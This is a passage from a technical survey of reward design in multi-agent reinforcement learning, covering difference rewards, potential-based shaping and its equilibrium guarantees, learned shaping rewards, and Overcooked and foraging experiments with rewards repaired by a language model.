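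The experiment had six versions, in which agents attended between one and six nights a week. The team reward led to poor results in all six. Difference rewards that used an average action as the default did well in every version, but those that used attending every night as the default did badly when agents attended only a few nights. All these rewards are aligned, so the differences in results come from learnability. In further tests, the team reward was adequate for small teams but became steadily less useful as teams grew into the hundreds.

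### Comparisons with local rewards

In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) had 40 agents collect tokens of different values on a 20-by-20 grid, with the most valuable tokens in one corner. Agents rewarded for the tokens they collected themselves all headed for that corner and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents given the team reward did only slightly better and learned slowly. Agents given difference rewards collected tokens nearly optimally when the default was an average action. With 100 agents on a larger grid, those given the team reward fell further behind, while those given difference rewards still did well.

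The harm from the local reward depended on where the tokens were. When Tumer and Agogino put moderately valuable tokens around the best ones, selfish agents crowding toward the corner picked up enough on the way to help the team. When they scattered the valuable tokens at random, selfish agents again did worse. A local reward that works on one map may therefore fail on another.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) repeated the comparison, training every version with MAPPO, a modern learner. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a simulated fire. The simulator computes a difference reward by replaying a step without one agent's firefighting. The local reward counts the cells an agent treats on or beside burning ground. The burn score measures how much of the map burns and for how long.

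| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a learned critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight paired runs. It still did best after Moghaddasi made ground crews carry water and relaxed the rules for firebreaks, scoring 11.3 per cent against 21.2 for the team reward and 17.5 for the local reward (lower is better). The local reward beat the team reward here, unlike in the token task, probably because treating cells near a fire usually helps. But the local reward also credits two agents for treating the same cell and credits work that saves nothing.

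### Removing an agent for one step or for the whole episode

In a multi-step task, the proof applies only if the comparison removes the agent's influence from the entire episode. Tumer and Agogino give an example with two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 can take the larger token one step before agent 1 would reach it, or leave it to agent 1 and take the smaller one. If agents earn what they collect, agent 2 takes the larger token and the team ends with 10 instead of 15. Neither agent can then gain by changing only its own behavior.

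Without agent 2, agent 1 would collect 10. Agent 2's difference reward over the episode is therefore $10 - 10 = 0$ for taking the larger token and $15 - 10 = 5$ for taking the smaller one, so agent 2 chooses correctly.

Now suppose the designer removes agent 2 for only one step at a time. When agent 2 takes the larger token, its presence adds 10. At the next step the token is gone whether or not agent 2 is there, so the difference is zero. Agent 2 therefore receives a total of 10 for taking the larger token and 5 for taking the smaller one, so it makes the same mistake as a selfish agent. The proof fails because the subtracted term at the second step depends on what agent 2 did at the first.

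Moghaddasi's difference reward has this limitation because it replays only a single step. An agent earns nothing for a firebreak that stops flames several steps later. The large improvement in the burn score shows that a one-step version can still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with the team's reward over the whole task.

### Estimating what would have happened

A designer can calculate a difference reward exactly only with a formula for the team's performance or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and replay it. If events are random, the two replays being compared must also use the same random events. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in the two replays, the variance of the difference reward rose 934-fold. Almost half the values were negative, although firefighting in this simulator can never increase burning.

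Without a simulator, an algorithm must learn the missing term. COMA, a method from 2018, trains a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take, then compares the prediction for the chosen action with the average. The learned credit in the wildfire table comes from a critic of this kind. Four of these critics explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. MAPPO rescales advantages, so the size alone might not matter. A more serious problem is that each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can predict returns well and still compare actions badly, because most of the variation in returns comes from the fire and only a little from any one agent's choice.

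Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, instead learn the immediate reward function, which is easier to predict than the long-term return. They compared this method with COMA and with difference rewards computed from the true reward function, in teams of three and eight. In a pursuit task, the learned version beat COMA and came close to the version that used the true function. In a task where eight rovers had to spread out over landmarks, it did much worse than the version that used the true function, probably because small errors in predicted reward can be larger than the difference in reward between two actions.

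Yang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Individual Difference Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned difference reward to the team reward. If the differences were exact, the sum would still agree with the team reward, since both parts change in the same direction, but including the team reward brings back some of its noise. Their agents won about 40 per cent of the time on two very hard StarCraft battles where every other method they compared failed, including MAPPO and COMA.

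Recent work applies the same idea to teams of language models, where one model's output becomes part of the next one's input. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses estimates of each agent's contribution that take little computation to discourage free-riding, the language-model counterpart of the lazy agent. The obvious way to measure a contribution is to delete an agent's text and see how much worse the final answer becomes, but the drop in quality partly reflects how well the model writing that answer handles missing text. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that the deletion gives the model that writes the final report an input unlike those it has learned to handle.

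*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids deletion by comparing an agent's action with others it might have taken. In the teams it studies, agents act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. The method subtracts the team reward expected just before the agent acts, which depends on earlier agents' actions but not on the agent's own. To estimate this expected reward, it fits a score to each agent's possible actions so that the scores add up to the team reward, then samples how later agents would respond. It needs no extra reward evaluations.

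In simulated tasks with two agents, this method did slightly worse than giving every agent the shared reward, with a shortfall from the best possible reward of 0.125 compared with 0.116. With ten agents it did better, with a shortfall of 0.102 compared with 0.125, as one would expect if noise from teammates is the main problem. The evidence from language models is weaker. In a team of four models writing code, the method cut the shortfall during training by 61 per cent, but most of the gain came from one of the ten programming tasks. Without that task, the reduction was 24 per cent.

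Separate scores for each agent also fail to capture rewards that depend on combinations of actions. If two agents earn 1 when their choices match and −1 when they differ, the value of each choice depends on what the other agent does. Deshmukh and colleagues added scores for pairs of actions, which raised the share of reward variation the model explained from 18 to 64 per cent in a task of this type. This method works best for small teams because the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

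### When no agent can succeed alone

Suppose a site is worth 10 points only if three rovers observe it together. The first two rovers to arrive add nothing. When the third arrives, the team would lose all 10 points if any one of them were removed, so each receives a difference reward of 10. Until three rovers first observe the site together, the difference reward is as uninformative as the team reward.

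Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, address this with hypothetical partners. Their method adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how much the team's performance would improve. In outline, with $n$ copies, the agent's reward is based on

$$G(z \text{ with } n \text{ extra copies of agent } i) - G(z).$$

A lone rover at the site receives an ordinary difference reward of zero, but adding two imagined copies of it would complete the group and raise the team's total by 10. This gives the rover an incentive to go there and wait. Potential-based shaping can also guide agents early on, and some researchers combine it with difference rewards.

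D++ provides extra guidance but loses the guarantee of alignment, because $G(z)$, the term it subtracts, depends on what the agent does. Suppose the lone rover could instead observe a site worth 4 that needs only one rover. The team would earn 4 there and nothing at the larger site, but the imagined partners make waiting at the larger site worth 10. Dividing that gain between the two copies leaves 5, so the rover is still rewarded more for waiting, even if real partners never come. Copies also help only when the partners can be alike. Imagining more identical vehicles does not help at a site that needs a drone and two ground vehicles.

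Even perfect alignment doesn't remove poor equilibria like the one in the climbing game. In a one-step game, changing one agent's action has the same effect on that agent's difference reward as on the team reward, so both rewards produce the same Nash equilibria. Suppose a team of two agents earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Once both choose B, an agent that switches to A alone lowers both its difference reward and the team reward by 6.

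In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer (2015) model two learning agents. The probability that an agent chooses an action rises or falls according to how that action's reward compares with the agent's average. They prove that when the best action currently earns less than average, a difference reward leaves it with a higher probability after the next update than the team reward does.

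In the A-or-B game, suppose each agent starts by choosing A, the better action, 20 per cent of the time. One update lowers that to about 9 per cent under the team reward and about 16 per cent under this version of the difference reward, so agents still move away from A, but more slowly. The decline is slower because this version includes a constant that shrinks the relative gap between the two actions' rewards. Adding the same constant to the team reward would slow the decline just as much.

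## Shaping by potentials: what the guarantee covers

When a site needs three rovers, the first rover to arrive earns nothing from the team reward or from its difference reward. Potential-based shaping can reward it for arriving without changing which behavior is best over the whole episode. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher the more promising the state is. Whenever the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives, on top of its usual reward,

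$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the learner already uses. If the potential is 10 minus the rover's distance from the site and $\gamma = 1$, each step toward the site earns 1 and each step away costs 1.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

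$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, as $+\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ when the agent arrives and as $-\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential to zero once the episode is over. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent cannot affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from that state by the same amount.

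With a discount factor of 1, the shaping rewards around a closed loop sum to zero. An agent that moves through states with potentials 2, 5, 3 and back to 2 receives +3, −2 and −1. In the example from Klassen's slides, a bonus of 3 for each step forward gave round trips a positive total reward. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back subtracts 3, and the round trip loses the 2 points that the task deducts for two steps. With a potential, the circling bicycle would also have lost on one side of each circle the bonus it gained on the other.

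Discounting makes this harder to see. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same loop has a discounted total of −0.54. But an agent that stands still for three steps in the state with potential 2 also receives −0.54, so it gains nothing by going round the loop.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that the guarantee fails if the final potential is not set to zero, because agents can influence where an episode ends. Suppose a match has a time limit, and the potential is 8 when the ball is near the opponent's goal and 0 at the halfway line. Without discounting, a team holding the ball near the goal when time runs out keeps 8 more points of shaping reward than a team at the halfway line, even though neither has scored. Setting the final potential to zero removes this difference.

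The same rule would make the item reward harmless in the heavy-box example. Suppose an agent's potential is $w$ times the number of items it holds. The agent still gets $w$ for each item it picks up, but it loses $5w$ when the episode ends. Collecting items is then worth nothing overall, whatever the value of $w$, while lifting the box is still worth 10.

### From one agent to a team

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless it only rescales the task's own reward.

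In a team, an agent's best policy depends on what its teammates do, so *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) analyses Nash equilibria rather than a single agent's optimal policy. The proof fixes every agent's policy except agent $i$'s. Agent $i$ then faces a single-agent problem, and shaping changes its return by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whichever policy it adopts. A policy is therefore a best response with shaping if and only if it is one without shaping. The same argument applies to each agent, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. Agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

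If all agents share a team reward, shaping also leaves each agent's ranking of complete joint policies the same as the team's. Over a whole episode, the shaped reward is therefore aligned in the same sense as the difference reward. Shaping gives an agent earlier feedback, but unlike the difference reward, it removes none of the noise from teammates, because the agent still receives the full team reward.

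Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse for games of many steps in which agents may have different rewards. Their proof uses a small counterexample. Suppose an extra reward gives 3 for moving from state 1 to state 2, and nothing for moving from state 2 to state 3 or directly from state 1 to state 3. Without discounting, no potential can produce these numbers, because both routes from state 1 to state 3 would have to give the same total. Now suppose the task itself gives 1.5 for the direct route and nothing for the route through state 2. The agent should go directly, but with the extra reward it gets 3 by going through state 2 and only 1.5 by going directly.

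The converse shows only that such a task exists for every reward of another form, not that all of these rewards do harm. The original item reward isn't potential-based, yet at $w = 0.5$ lifting the box is still the best behavior. But to know that, a designer has to know what the box is worth and how many items an agent can collect. A designer doesn't need to know either to be sure that a potential is safe in this sense.

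### A different starting guess

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns, $Q(s,a)$, with one entry for each action in each state. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry and corrects the table as rewards arrive. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on this learner as starting with a different table.

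Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, with $\gamma = 1$ and no reward from the task. If its table starts at zero and it receives shaping, the error it corrects is $3 + 0 - 0 = 3$. If it receives no shaping but its entries for the two states start at 2 and 5, the error is $0 + 5 - 2 = 3$. The two tables always differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action there, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions behaves identically with either table. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning at once. An agent's teammates face the same behavior whether it received shaping or a different starting table.

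A potential is therefore the designer's initial guess of how much each state is worth. Lu and colleagues show that when this guess is exactly right for a given equilibrium, an agent needs to look only one step ahead, because its immediate shaped reward already measures how good an action is. In the passing example from the first section, the player would receive the pass's full advantage of 0.295 at once. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the game and, if it had several equilibria, chosen one of them.

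A bad guess only slows a lone Q-learner that keeps exploring, because the learner eventually corrects it. In a team, the guess also affects how each agent behaves early on, and so what its teammates learn to expect from it. By the time the agents correct the guess, they may have settled on a poor equilibrium.

### Three equilibria and two potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game with two agents and six states. In state 1, agent 1 alone decides whether the pair goes to state 2 or state 3. The pair always continues from state 3 to state 6 and receives a reward of +9. In state 2, each agent chooses a or b. If their choices match, they reach state 4 and receive +10; otherwise they reach state 5 and receive −10.

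The game has three equilibria: taking the safe route, both agents choosing a, and both choosing b. Choosing different actions isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 would gain by taking the safe route.

One set of agents received a good potential of 5, 10 and 15 in states 1, 2 and 4, and zero elsewhere. Another set received a bad potential, which moved the 15 from state 4 to state 5, the state reached when the agents' actions differ. The table shows the total shaping reward for each route, with the potential set to zero after the episode ends.

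| Route | Task reward | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (states 1, 2, 4) | +10 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 |
| Differ (states 1, 2, 5) | −10 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 |
| Safe (states 1, 3, 6) | +9 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 |

Shaping lowers every route's total reward by 5, the potential of state 1, so neither potential changes how the routes rank. Devlin and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents for 100,000 episodes without discounting and repeated each experiment 100 times.

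| Extra reward | Optimal behavior (matching) at the end of training |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Good potential | 100% |
| Bad potential | 0% |

After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became. Agents with the bad potential all settled on the safe route within 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle.

The rewards in the game may explain why the bad potential was so harmful. If the agents match with probability $p$, going to state 2 earns $10p - 10(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 0.95. The bad potential made state 5 look attractive at first, so the agents would often have failed to match and been punished. Once agent 1 had learned to expect this, the safe route was its better choice, so the pair had few chances to practise matching.

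Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus that wasn't potential-based, which gave agents 5, 10 and 30 for entering states 1, 2 and 5. Excluding the 5 that every episode starts with, the total reward for differing was now $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route. These agents learned to differ, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. No agents with potential-based shaping settled on that behavior, even when the potential encouraged it.

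The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but not which equilibrium the agents reach. Success rates of 100 and 0 per cent are both consistent with that guarantee. This pair lost only one point under the bad potential, scoring 9 instead of 10, but the theorem does not limit how much worse one equilibrium can be than another.

### Potentials that change during training

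Designers often want to revise a potential as training goes on, for example by computing it from the critic's latest estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the agent pays back on leaving a state exactly the potential that the state had when the agent entered. With $t$ and $t'$ for the times of arrival in $s$ and $s'$, the shaping reward becomes

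$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t).$$

Suppose an agent enters a state when the state's potential is 4, and the program then raises the potential to 7. When the agent leaves, the shaping reward must subtract 4. If it subtracted 7, the agent would lose 3 points just because the update happened while it was in that state, and the sum would no longer telescope.

The potential can keep changing throughout training. One test assigned each state in a maze a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. The agent still learned the shortest route, which takes 41 steps, but more slowly than without shaping. A table of starting values can't reproduce this shaping because it contains only the potentials from before training.

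Devlin and Kudenko then used random potentials in the coordination game, with the safe reward cut from 9 to 5. Even when the random numbers strongly favored choosing different actions, the agents always ended at one of the original equilibria. Unshaped agents learned to match less than 10 per cent of the time, and both groups with random potentials learned to match more often. Neither potential contained useful advice, so the benefit must have come from disturbing the agents' exploration.

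Unshaped agents matched 72 per cent of the time in the earlier experiment, even though the safe route was more tempting there. That experiment ran for 100,000 episodes, whereas this one ran for 500 and reduced exploration by 1 per cent after each. The learner's settings can evidently affect which equilibrium a team reaches as much as the rewards do.

Changing potentials also need care in algorithms that store experience and reuse it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against recomputing the potential of the state the agent enters while keeping the old potential of the state it leaves, because the terms then no longer cancel. Recomputing both from the current potential restores the correct form. Each revision of the potential still slightly changes the agent's learning problem, though, and the theorem doesn't show how well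 the agent will learn under those conditions.

### Combining potentials with difference rewards

Potentials give early guidance and difference rewards remove noise from teammates, so it makes sense to use both. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) tested two ways of combining them. The team's performance in state $s$ is $G(s)$, and its performance there without agent $i$ is $G(s_{-i})$.

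| Method | Agent $i$'s reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ | Equilibria it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| CaP (counterfactual as potential) | $G(s') + \gamma G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i})$ | Those of the team reward |
| DRiP (difference reward with potential-based shaping) | $G(s') - G(s'_{-i}) + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | Those of the difference reward |

CaP uses the team's performance without the agent as the agent's potential. Over an episode the two added terms telescope, leaving the team reward, so CaP keeps the full guarantee. The designer also doesn't have to invent a potential. With DRiP, telescoping removes the potential but leaves the difference reward. If that reward is computed by removing an agent for only one step at a time, it can have different equilibria from the team reward, as in the two-token example in the previous section.

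DRiP nevertheless performed best in all the main comparisons. In the first task, 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach. A section is worth most with seven visitors, so the best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. With one move per episode, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But the potential assigned agents to sections in exactly those numbers, so it nearly gave them the solution.

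A different potential, which encouraged slight overcrowding everywhere, lowered the final performance of both DRiP and ordinary shaping of the team reward, but it lowered DRiP's less. Even with this potential, DRiP performed as well as the shaped team reward did with its best potential.

In the second task, four agents observed points of interest on a grid. The potential was an agent's distance from the center, where all four started, and used no information about where the valuable points were. On a 100-by-100 grid with occasional movement failures, DRiP raised team performance by 196 per cent over difference rewards alone. Difference rewards were a weak baseline there, since agents rewarded only for their own observations did better. Adding the same potential to those local rewards also helped, but less.

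CaP outperformed the plain team reward in both tasks. In the beach task, it did worse than the hand-written potential when agents had one move, but better when they had five. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the guarantee is essential and DRiP when performance matters more.

### Whether shaped agents find the best policy in practice

Wang and colleagues object that most existing ways of using individual rewards do not always promote teamwork and are sometimes counterproductive. Potential-based shaping does not change the objective, but their objection can still apply to how agents learn, as the coordination game shows.

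The misleading reward from earlier, a penalty for distance to the nearest box not yet lifted, shows how this can happen step by step. Suppose the designer uses minus that distance as the potential, and the second box is 20 metres from the first. While the agents stand beside the first box, the potential is 0. When they lift it, the second box becomes the nearest and the potential falls to −20. Lifting therefore gives a team reward of 10 and a shaping reward of −20, for a net reward of −10.

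The agents will recover the 20 points later, either by walking to the second box or when the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode. But an untrained critic predicts a future reward of zero, so its first estimate of the advantage of lifting is −10, and the policy update makes lifting less likely. If the agents stop lifting before the critic learns to predict the recovered points, they stay stuck beside the first box, even though the shaped objective still ranks every joint policy correctly.

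The equivalence between shaping and starting with a table of values holds for learners that store a separate entry for each action in each state, but a neural network changes its estimates for many states at once. Bahrpeyma reports that, in one experiment, adding a constant to every potential changed how well deep learners performed, although in theory it should make no difference.

Potentials can still be a good choice. In the same game where a bad potential reduced success from 72 per cent to zero, a good one raised it to 100 per cent. The objection is strongest when a task has several equilibria and the designer doesn't know which states lead to the good one, because the theorem doesn't help in choosing a potential.

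### Learning the extra reward instead

One response is to learn the dense reward from the agents' own results. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train on a reward produced by a neural network. In the second, the program compares pairs of recorded segments by how much of the original reward each earned, then adjusts the network so that its rewards add up to more for the segment that earned more. The learned reward replaces the original in training, so the telescoping argument doesn't apply.

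Abboud and Gal prove a different guarantee. They call two rewards "total-order equivalent" if both rank every pair of trajectories the same way. If each agent's learned reward is equivalent to its original one whenever its teammates' policies are held fixed, the game with the learned rewards has the same Nash equilibria as the original game.

This result depends on stronger assumptions than potential-based shaping does. The same joint action in the same state must always produce the same result, and the proof assumes that teammates' actions are predictable from their histories. Chance matters because a learned reward, like $\sqrt{G}$ in the previous section, can rank guaranteed outcomes correctly but gambles incorrectly. Agents trained with PPO constantly face such gambles because they choose their actions partly at random.

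The ranking must also be exact for all trajectories, but the network only approximates it from segments of 16 steps. In most of the experiments, the original reward arrived every 20 steps. If segments start at random, about a fifth of them contain no reward, and with a delay of 30 steps, nearly half contain none.

In the experiments, agents move around a 20-by-20 grid in which 30 per cent of the cells are obstacles. Each agent receives a new goal whenever it reaches its current one. It earns 0.01 for every step onto a waypoint along a computed path, but the program accumulates these rewards and delivers them in batches. The table compares final results for 16 agents trained with IPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent has a critic that uses only local information. The figures are totals of the waypoint reward, averaged over ten runs.

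| Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when the waypoint reward arrived immediately, but it did much better than either alternative with delayed rewards. The potential was based on distance along the grid's rows and columns, which ignores walls. On a map with this many obstacles, it would often have pointed agents toward dead ends. The comparison therefore supports Wang and colleagues' complaint about individual rewards in practice, but only for a rather crude potential.

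The totals also don't show that the ARMS agents in these runs reached almost no goals. With 16 agents and IPPO, the whole group reached about one goal in every two 256-step episodes. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could collect a waypoint reward on about half their steps by moving back and forth. Because the agents blocked one another early in training, the reward network learned from little else and rewarded that kind of behavior. The agents then repeated it, which left the network with even less variety to learn from.

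Raising the weight on exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 helped in most cases. The 16 IPPO agents reached about eight goals per episode, and 32 agents reached about 30 instead of 2 or 3. Eight agents trained with MAPPO stayed close to one goal per episode. Abboud and Gal give these figures only for ARMS, so it's unclear whether agents trained without it would have reached more goals.

Agents can collect reward by moving back and forth because the original waypoint reward is given for stepping onto a waypoint, with no penalty for stepping off. Even a perfectly order-equivalent reward would preserve this flaw, as would adding potential-based shaping to the waypoint reward. Both guarantees preserve the equilibria of the reward the designer starts with, even if that reward is a poor proxy for reaching goals.

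The best evidence for ARMS comes from runs with the higher exploration weight, tested on 50 maps that the agents had not seen in training. Agents trained with ARMS generally collected waypoint reward faster than the others. With 32 IPPO agents, ARMS had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 under potential-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. However, each agent had its own goal and reward, so these experiments do not show whether ARMS would work for a team that shares a single sparse reward.

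## Which agent should receive the intermediate reward

Potential-based shaping lets each agent have its own potential, so a designer still has to choose which agents to reward when something useful happens. Event bonuses, such as points for putting an ingredient into a pot, require the same choice. The choice matters most when one agent does the work and another triggers the rewarded event.

In one Overcooked kitchen, Forced Coordination, this happens with every ingredient. A counter separates the two chefs. The supplier can reach the onions and dishes, and the cook can reach the pots. The supplier must put onions on the counter, the cook must move them into a pot and start cooking, and the supplier must then pass a dish for the finished soup.

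Urgun and Gungor trained chefs in this kitchen with MAPPO, computing each chef's advantage from that chef's own reward. An episode lasts 400 steps. Only a three-onion soup earns the 20 delivery points, and each chef receives 10 of them. The built-in extra rewards are 3 points for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each run lasted 409,600 steps, with five runs per reward. The scores below count only delivery points.

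| Reward during training | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extra rewards to the acting chef only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same extra rewards, split equally | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| Extra rewards repaired by a language model | 87.2 | 27.4 |

A score of 65.6 means a little over three soups per episode, and 0.4 means one soup in fifty episodes. The chefs delivered no soup without extra rewards, and how well they did with the rewards depended on who received them.

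### Changing only the recipient

When only the chef who performs an action receives the extra reward for it, the supplier gets no reward for passing an onion until the cook delivers a valid soup, which almost never happens early in training. The equal split rewards the supplier as soon as the cook uses the onion.

Urgun and Gungor repeated the comparison with the repaired reward, which pays a total of 6 for a useful ingredient placement. If $\ell_i$ is 1 when chef $i$ makes such a placement and 0 otherwise, the original reward $\rho_i$ and the control $\tilde\rho_i$ are

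$$\rho_i = \alpha\,\ell_i + \beta \sum_j \ell_j, \qquad \tilde\rho_i = (\alpha + 2\beta)\,\ell_i,$$

with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$. When the cook places an onion, the original gives the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5, while the control gives the cook all 6. Urgun and Gungor left the other terms alone, and replayed all 120,000 evaluation steps to confirm that the team's total extra reward was the same under both rules.

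The score fell by 67.7 points, from about 68 with the original reward to 0.4, and it fell in all five runs. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Only the supplier can provide ingredients, so the cook had nothing to cook once the supplier stopped. The baseline score of about 68 is from this test, which used different random seeds from the main comparison.

In the control, the supplier still received a reward when the cook collected a valid soup. That reward wasn't enough for the pair to learn, presumably because it arrives only after they have already done almost everything right. Giving the supplier a quarter of the placement reward, which arrives earlier, was enough. Urgun and Gungor did not test smaller shares, so a smaller share might also have worked.

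They also tested a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef has separate ingredients, dishes, and a serving counter, and both can use two shared pots. The equal split scored 194.8 there, and the repaired reward scored 380.4. A chef can make a soup alone here, so rewarding only the acting chef might work well, but they did not test this.

### Rewards for soup that nobody ordered

The built-in rewards have another fault, unrelated to who receives them. They give 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, including invalid soups, which the team can't sell. In five further runs that gave these rewards only to the chef who acted, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups over 150 episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

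The reward amounts help explain why. The cook gets 24 points from three onions either way. One valid soup gives 9 points for the placements, 5 for the pickup and 10 for the delivery, while three one-onion soups give 9 for the placements and 15 for the pickups. Under the poor allocation, the one-onion soups are more attractive because the cook gets points sooner and doesn't have to wait for a supplier who rarely passes onions.

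Under the equal split, the cook earns 18.5 from one valid soup and 16.5 from three small ones, counting 3 for each dish. Chefs trained this way still delivered 1.2 invalid soups per episode, but they delivered valid ones too.

Correcting the event without correcting the allocation achieved nothing. The table follows the language model's repairs, with one training run for each version.

| Reward | Score | Invalid soups per episode |
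|---|---|---|
| Built-in, to the acting chef | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid cooking and pickups | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared placement reward added, with a small cost for holding a dish too early | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Remaining incentive to pick up invalid soup removed | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Supplier also paid when the cook collects a valid soup | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The penalties stopped the chefs from making worthless soup, but the supplier still had no early reward for passing onions, so the chefs made no soup at all.

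The scores in this table are biased upward because Urgun and Gungor used them to choose the winning reward. The reward that scored 128.7 here scored 87.2 on fresh seeds and about 68 in the recipient test. Its lead over the equal split is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −8.8 to 50.3 points. After twice as much training, the repaired reward reached 168.0, but the interval for its lead still included zero. The evidence that the supplier needs a share is much stronger, since every average was close to zero when the supplier received none.

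### Each agent's nearest food

In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect three pieces of food on a 10-by-10 grid, and both must be beside a piece to load it. Urgun and Gungor's hand-designed reward is given to each agent for getting closer to the food nearest to it. This sped up early learning, and the average score over training was nearly twice that of the team reward alone. But the final score was 0.664 out of 1, compared with 0.704 for the team reward alone. That difference is well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.215 and 0.316).

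The food nearest to one agent may be a poor choice for the pair. Suppose agent 1 is 2 steps from food A and 6 from food B, while agent 2 is 9 from A and 5 from B. They can meet at B after 6 steps but at A only after 9. Agent 1 nevertheless receives the hand-designed reward for stepping toward A.

To detect this, Urgun and Gungor measure the distance to the best common target,

$$D^{\text{joint}}(s) = \min_{f} \max_i D_i(f, s),$$

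where $D_i(f,s)$ is agent $i$'s distance from food $f$. In the example it is 6, and it rises to 7 if agent 1 steps away from B. On recorded moves of this kind, where an agent approached its own nearest food but the common distance grew, the hand-designed reward paid 0.056 on average. The repaired reward charged 0.010 for them and raised the average payment for progress toward the common target from 0.031 to 0.086.

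Training with the repaired reward finished at 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.069. Agents collected all the food in 75 per cent of episodes, compared with 43 per cent under the hand-designed reward and 46 per cent under the team reward alone. Both extra rewards are given for approaching food, so much of the improvement may come from making each agent's extra reward depend on where its partner is.

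### How the language model repaired the rewards

Each reward is a short program that sums one to twelve named terms, such as a bonus for placing an ingredient. The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could read the simulator's code and the records of earlier training runs, edit the terms, and test its changes in short runs. In each of two rounds it produced two candidates for full training, and the program with the highest team reward became the starting point for the next round.

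The model also received measurements from a diagnostic program that Urgun and Gungor wrote for each task. In Overcooked, the program replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef using whatever is in front of it and once with the chef standing still. If picking up a worthless soup earns more than standing still, the reward favors the wrong action. Picking up the soup earned 5 more than standing still under the built-in rewards and 0.01 less under the selected reward.

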